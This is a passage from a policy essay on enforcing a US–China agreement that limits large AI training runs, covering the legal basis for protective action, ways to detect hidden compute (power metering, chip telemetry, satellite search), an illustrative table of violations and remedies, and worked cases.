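The legal basis for protective actions is much weaker. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also apply this right to imminent attacks, but training a model is not an armed attack, and the harm might come much later or never. States outside the agreement would not have consented to protective actions. Even between parties to the agreement, the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

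Scher and colleagues cite historical examples that are not entirely encouraging: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. Bombing also made verification harder. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years, and Iran has still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips but leave the attacker unable to find out whether a copy of the model had survived.

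### Leaving the agreement

The draft makes withdrawal much harder than the Kyoto Protocol did. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must also remove its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still take protective actions against it.

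A government that wanted to leave the agreement to build superintelligence would probably not give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or they could put important data centres in third countries. Chips could also need regular permission from several governments to keep working.

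These measures would reduce the need for bombing, but a government with such a switch could use it to disable its rival's AI industry in an unrelated crisis, and so could a hacker who gained control of it.

### Milder remedies and automatic inspections

Daley, whose essay the reference agreement is based on, proposes a much less drastic response. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. He also calls for a fast challenge process and graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. Tougher inspections are a sensible first response because they also provide better evidence. But Daley does not specify which violations would be significant or how long a violator would have to correct one.

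Cutting off market access would be a useful penalty only if the violator had some access to lose. By November 2026 the United States had banned sales of its best AI chips to China. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered very few. An agreement might therefore have to restore some chip trade before losing it could serve as a penalty.

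*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, addresses the problem of blocked inspections. It examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Almost half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution, whose findings are harder to dismiss as political. These institutions also used cameras and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

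Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a monitoring network for a multilateral AI treaty. The network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unusual pattern of computation would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states have been reluctant to request formal challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make an accusation.

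It would also prevent the United States or China from vetoing an inspection, but only if the false-alarm rate were low. Suppose nobody cheats and the sensors in the earlier example examine 2,000 large computations. One sensor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would trigger 100 unnecessary inspections. Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm each alarm would reduce the number to five, well within the MIRI draft's annual limit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to future work and do not specify what should happen if the inspectors find a violation.

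In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty". Training runs above a compute limit would need strict oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable, even when the developer had followed every rule. But a pause order would work only if the developer or its government obeyed it, so the treaty would still need a remedy for refusal.

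### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain rivals without an agreement. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think the threat already exists because large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage.

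This approach spares governments from negotiating a definition of breach or giving inspectors access to secret facilities. But each government has to decide for itself when a rival has gone too far, and the rival may not know what that government's limit is. Critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments could see enough of each other's progress or act quickly enough to stop it. Sabotage might only delay a project, and an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

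Even an uncertain threat may discourage a reckless project, as supporters can argue, but it would also leave cautious governments unsure whether lawful work was safe from attack. The MIRI draft is better in this respect because it has measurable limits and a procedure for resolving suspicions. Its weakness is that a state may use force before the procedure has finished.

Research on verification offers little guidance on how to respond to violations. A 2025 survey of mechanisms for verifying AI agreements excluded enforcement, and *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) did not specify what governments should do after a detection. Negotiators can therefore find detailed advice on detecting violations but much less on how strong the evidence must be for each remedy.

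## How could the line be drawn for an undisclosed training run?

A penalty for a hidden training run is useful only if someone can detect the run in time and prove enough about it. Inspectors could do both much more easily at a data centre they already know about than at an undeclared one.

### Evidence from a known site

When a large group of chips trains a model, the chips compute at high power, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to track this cycle with a meter on the building's power supply, so that inspectors would not have to trust the operator's records. They tested whether the method could tell training from inference, in which a finished model answers requests. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, five minutes of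 readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

At that rate, a meter that judged each five-minute period separately would raise about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues also combine the readings from a whole day, which allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. But they tested the method on simulated power data, not at a real data centre. The method also detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

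The chips provide another source of evidence. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine routine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, to classify 1,404 real computing jobs. They identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. Accuracy was much lower on the hardest disguised jobs, and the tests used machines with at most eight chips. The readings are useful only if the operator cannot alter them, which would require more secure hardware.

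Neither method shows how large a run was. To measure that, inspectors would need something like the "compute accounting" described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it, partly by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run.

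Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, the remainder is enough for only about a tenth of a forbidden run. But if a tenth goes unexplained every month, the unexplained hours will add up to enough for a whole run within ten months. Inspectors therefore have to carry those hours forward instead of starting each month at zero.

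Scher and Thiergart warned that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, although physical inspections could often take their place. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They also thought satellites and spies could reveal the broad shape of a country's computing industry but were of limited use for learning what its chips were computing.

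### Finding a site nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can find most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary commercial buildings.

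The estimate relies on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres. It recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to establish the smallest size that anyone can detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than finding one in a large country. Scher and colleagues had also judged, without testing it, that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

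If a government deliberately hides a site, the estimate no longer holds. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a facility at the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

Inspectors could supplement satellite images with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists suppliers' records, security cameras, infrared images and inspections of suspect sites. The research organisation Epoch AI already combines several kinds of public evidence, finding data centres through news and satellite images and then studying permits and company disclosures (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). It also measures cooling equipment to work out a site's power capacity (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). One site it has measured has about 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 megawatts of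 computing equipment, not far above the estimated detection limit, although the owner had not tried to hide it (Epoch AI, *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*).

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for buildings, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But some existing chips may be hard to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for. Most of those may be in ordinary use, but a tenth of them could complete a 10^26 run in about a month.

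### Could anyone respond before the run finished?

The time a run takes is its size divided by the number of chips and the useful speed of each one. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 100,000 chips need

10^26 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

which is about 29 days. (The earlier figure of under twelve days assumed 10^15 useful operations a second, more than an H100 achieves.) The table compares several sites, assuming that each uses all its chips for a single run.

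| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the estimated detection limit | 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| Lake Mariner | 20,000 | 35 hours | 145 days |
| Large illustrative site | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Google's Omaha site, September 2026 | 199,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
| The Omaha site as projected for late 2028 | 904,000 | 46 minutes | 3 days |

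The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. The site is lawful and publicly known, and is in the table only for scale.

During the Vienna Convention's three-month notice period, the 100,000-chip site could finish three forbidden runs and the Omaha site six. The notice period would leave time to stop a run only at a site near the detection limit, where the run would take more than nine months.

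The MIRI draft's deadlines, five days for clarification and 24 hours for access, are much shorter. If the Executive Council approved an inspection immediately, inspectors could arrive after six days, about a fifth of the way through a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips. But the draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP, which even 10,000 chips could exceed before the clarification was due. A run on 100,000 chips could exceed it long before inspectors had to be let in. The draft therefore has to rely on its rules on declared facilities and advance approval to prevent the run from starting. It would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored because, as Scher and colleagues calculate, sixteen would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even under optimistic assumptions.

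Faster chips shorten all these times, and they also make satellites less useful, because a satellite image can reveal how much heat a building gives off but not how much computing its chips do with the electricity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to go from about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt to about 2,290 by late 2028. At those rates, 10 megawatts of computing equipment would take 344 days to complete a 10^26 run today and 126 days in late 2028.

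### An illustrative scale of violations

The following scheme is an illustration for the reference agreement. No government or researcher has proposed it, and negotiators would need to test its numbers. It assumes that the three-member board suggested earlier can decide by majority, and that the two countries trade enough chips that halting this trade would hurt.

| Violation | Severity test | Evidence needed | Cure period | Remedy |
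|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late declaration | The state declares the run itself within 7 days of its start | The declaration and the chip records | 7 days to supply missing records | Closer monitoring of the company for a year |
| Modest excess | An undeclared run of up to 1.5 times the compute limit, which the state reports before anyone accuses it | The state's report, checked against chip-hours | Stop at once; 14 days to open the records and the model to inspectors | Monitoring of all the company's training for two years; a second excess in that time goes to the board |
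| Large hidden run | An undeclared run estimated at more than twice the limit | Two independent kinds of evidence, and a board finding that the violation is at least 90 per cent likely | 24 hours to stop; 30 days to disclose the model | Material breach: chip trade stops, and the injured state may suspend its duty to declare runs |
| Falsified records or refused access | A deliberately false record, or a refusal that outlasts the cure period | Proof of the falsehood or refusal, but not of a forbidden run | 72 hours to admit inspectors, or 14 days if the site is switched off; none for deliberate falsification | Chip trade stops when the period ends; material breach after 7 more days, or at once for falsification |

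The compute limit has a precedent. Rahman and Tajdari note that a US executive order, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

The multiples of 1.5 and 2 allow for errors in measurement. Suppose inspectors know how many chips took part and for how long, but the useful speed might be anywhere between 3 and 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If they assume 4 × 10^14, they could estimate a lawful run of exactly 10^26 FLOP at 1.33 × 10^26. That is still below the upper bound for a modest excess, so this error should not make an honest company look like a serious violator. A run estimated at twice the limit would actually be at least 1.5 times the limit.

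Some violations fall outside the table, such as a run at 1.8 times the limit or a smaller run that the state did not report. The board would judge these by the factors discussed earlier, including intent, concealment and whether the harm can be reversed.

The agreement would also have to specify that the table replaces the rights in Article 60 for the violations it covers. The threshold for termination should be higher than for suspension, for example that the violator fails to correct a material breach for six more months. During a suspension, both sides would continue to maintain their chip registers and admit inspectors.

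### Why refusing access can be enough

Under the last row of the table, a state could commit a material breach without ever training a forbidden model. This is defensible because the agreement exists to give each side warning, and a state that shuts out inspectors removes that warning however it uses its chips. The MIRI draft has a related rule against deliberate concealment that impedes verification by other parties' satellites and sensors.

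If refusing an inspection also brought a lighter penalty than being caught with an undisclosed run, any government with something to hide would refuse. In the illustrative scheme, both lead to a material breach, so a guilty government gains little by keeping inspectors out.

A government that has complied with the agreement may still refuse an inspection to protect other secrets. The chips that train commercial models may also do intelligence or military work, and inspectors could learn a great deal about these uses. The penalty should therefore be for the refusal alone, because refusal is weak evidence of an undisclosed training run, just as it was weak evidence of hidden weapons in Iraq.

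The scheme also gives an innocent state with secrets to protect two ways to comply. It could offer evidence that answers the inspectors' question without revealing other work. Daley calls this requirement "filterability", though he says nobody has yet shown it would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government. The state could also switch off the site and take up to fourteen days to negotiate access. A power meter can confirm that the chips are off much more easily than it can show what they are computing.

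The option of switching off the site matters more as chips get faster. A 72-hour inspection deadline is a tenth of the time a 10^26 run takes on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but almost the whole run at the projected Omaha site. Negotiators could set the deadline at a tenth of the run time for the largest known site, which would be about eight hours by late 2028. Few governments could organise an inspection of a military facility that quickly, so stopping the computation would be more realistic than shortening the deadline again.

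### Three cases

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, which it does not have to declare. The run takes longer than expected and reaches 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company notices after the run has finished and tells the US government, which informs the secretariat the next day.

This is a modest excess. China has lost about a month's warning of one model, and a prompt report restores part of it. Inspectors should still check the figure, because a company might admit to a small violation to hide a large one. On 100,000 chips, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes 35 days, so records showing 140 days of training would contradict the company's account. If the records match, the company accepts two years of monitoring and China has no right to suspend anything. Some companies might then plan to run 20 per cent over the limit and report it afterwards. The rule on a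 second excess discourages this, as long as it also covers other companies with the same owner.

In another case, the evidence against China is more serious. Delivery records show that 100,000 H100-equivalents went to an undeclared Chinese site, and power records are consistent with nearly five months of continuous operation. Together, these records suggest a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. China says the chips are running weather simulations and refuses access to the site.

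The estimate of size is fairly robust, because even at the lowest useful speed the run would be 3.75 times the limit. But both sets of records show only that the chips were available and busy, and they would look much the same if China's explanation about the weather were true, so they are not enough to establish a large hidden run under the scheme. The United States would need evidence that the work was training, such as the rhythm of the site's power use or an engineer's testimony.

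A refusal to comply is much easier to prove than the run itself. The secretariat would ask for access and the board would order a pause of up to five days. If China neither admitted inspectors nor switched off the site within 72 hours, chip trade would stop. After seven more days the refusal would become a material breach, and the United States could begin a large undeclared run of its own. This process would take ten days, about 7 per cent of the time needed for a run this size. The United States would therefore have a reasonable chance of interrupting the run if the alarm came early, but not if the records became available only in the fifth month.

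If China opened the site on the eighth day and inspectors found a weather simulation, chip trade would resume. The United States would compensate China for any computing time lost to the pause, but not for trade lost after the 72-hour deadline, since China could have avoided that loss. If inspectors found that someone had replaced the records, the board would treat this as falsification.

In the third case, someone anonymously posts a powerful model online. Specialists in both countries estimate that its training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither country's register has enough unexplained chip-hours to account for that run. The signals of an undisclosed run are strong, but nobody can identify the operator.

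No row in the table applies yet, because there is no evidence that either state failed to declare a run on its territory. The estimate may be wrong. If the developer had found a method three times as efficient as usual, the run could have been within the limit. A third country could also be involved, since the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for would be enough for such a run.

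The agreement could instead require a joint investigation. Each government would have fourteen days to open its chip registers to the secretariat and question its suppliers, and a refusal would fall under the last row of the table. Both governments should reserve their rights in writing, so that months of cooperation would not count as acquiescence if the evidence later implicated one of them. A government that had trained the model and lied during the investigation would face findings for both the falsification and the hidden run.

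Meanwhile, a government that feared falling behind could respond without leaving the reference agreement, which allows either side to start a large run if it declares the run and accepts monitoring. The MIRI draft bans large runs altogether, so a run with no identifiable operator would put more pressure on governments to leave that agreement.

### Which interim measures could be reversed?

While the board is deciding, the parties need measures that do little lasting harm if the suspicion is wrong. Pausing the run is the most easily reversed, because developers routinely save a model's state during training and can continue from the last saved version. A five-day pause on 100,000 chips loses 12 million chip-hours, which the accuser could replace by providing computing time. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a monitored run that shows worrying capabilities. A similar power would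 be useful when the parties disagree about whether a run is lawful.

An order to preserve records is even less burdensome, and inspectors could seal storage devices without reading them. A short halt to chip sales can be reversed, but after a year the buyer may have found another supplier.

Inspections are hard to reverse because inspectors keep what they learn. Daley points out that even routine compliance data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A government could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. An early inspection should therefore be limited to a narrow question, such as whether the chips are training a model, and a wider search should wait for stronger evidence.

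Destroying chips or deleting a model cannot be undone, so neither works as an interim measure. Suspending the duty to declare runs is reversible in law, but the injured state might use the suspension to train a model and keep it after the agreement resumes. That risk is a reason to require a finding of material breach before suspension, even though Article 60 treats suspension as the temporary remedy.

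### When less computation is enough

The scheme works only while the amount of computation is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could then, after two years, do in 32 days what takes it 289 days now. A site that outsiders can barely detect would by that point be nearly as useful to a violator as one ten times its size is today.

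Better chips would add to this. If computing power per megawatt also increased as Epoch AI projects for Omaha, a 10-megawatt site in 2028 could do about as much as a 245-megawatt site can now. This estimate is rough because it combines a historical average with a projection for a single site, but both trends make violations easier to hide.

The agreement could lower its compute limit each year. The severity tests in the table are multiples of the limit, so they would adjust automatically. But after two years at that rate the limit would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and many more lawful projects would need declarations and checks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden sites to become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does. As the limit fell, it would therefore remain useful at declared sites but provide less assurance about undeclared ones.

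Progress may also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the reference agreement, if a company has already started a run that was lawful under the old limit, the state should have seven days to declare it without penalty.

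Some gains in capability require no large training run. Reasoning models, Daley's example, can gain new capabilities by using more computation to answer each question. A government that improved its models this way would not have violated the reference agreement, so its rival could not claim a material breach, however alarmed it was. The agreement therefore needs a separate right to call a review. The governments could also notify each other when a model passed certain tests, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026. A missed notification would therefore be a poor basis for a heavy penalty.

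A developer could also reach the same result through several runs below the limit. For example, two successive runs of 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP on the same model total 1.4 × 10^26. The agreement should therefore count all the computation used to train a model, including earlier runs it builds on. But it should not add up unrelated experiments, or a large company would exceed the limit even if none of its models did. Inspectors would need records of which model each run started from to tell these cases apart, so falsifying those records should be treated as seriously as falsifying chip-hours.

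### When a model has been copied

Once a forbidden run has finished, its most important product is a set of files. Inspectors can watch an engineer delete them from one computer but cannot prove that no other copy exists. If correcting the breach required proof of deletion, even a government that had deleted every copy could not correct it, and the suspension might last indefinitely.

The illustrative scheme therefore requires the violator, within thirty days, to let the other side test the model and see how it was trained. This cannot restore the lost warning, but the other government would learn what it now faces. The agreement could also ban the violator from using the model. That would be easier to check than deletion, because running a large model for many users takes many chips, and inspectors would already be monitoring those at declared sites. A small secret team could still use a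 copy, so the penalties have to account for the violator keeping some of the gain.

### When the best evidence is secret

The most convincing evidence of a hidden run may come from an informant or an intercepted message. The MIRI draft requires its technical body to share everything with both governments, so Beijing would see any report an American agency submitted about a secret Chinese project. The agency would therefore probably not submit one.

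In the reference agreement, a government could show secret intelligence to the board's independent member alone. That member could order the preservation of records, a short pause or a narrow inspection, but could not find a material breach based on evidence the accused had not seen. The intelligence would help inspectors choose which building to inspect, and the case for any heavier remedy would depend on what they found there. Both governments would still have to trust the independent member to keep the secret, and a government that feared a leak might prefer to wait for better evidence while the run continued.
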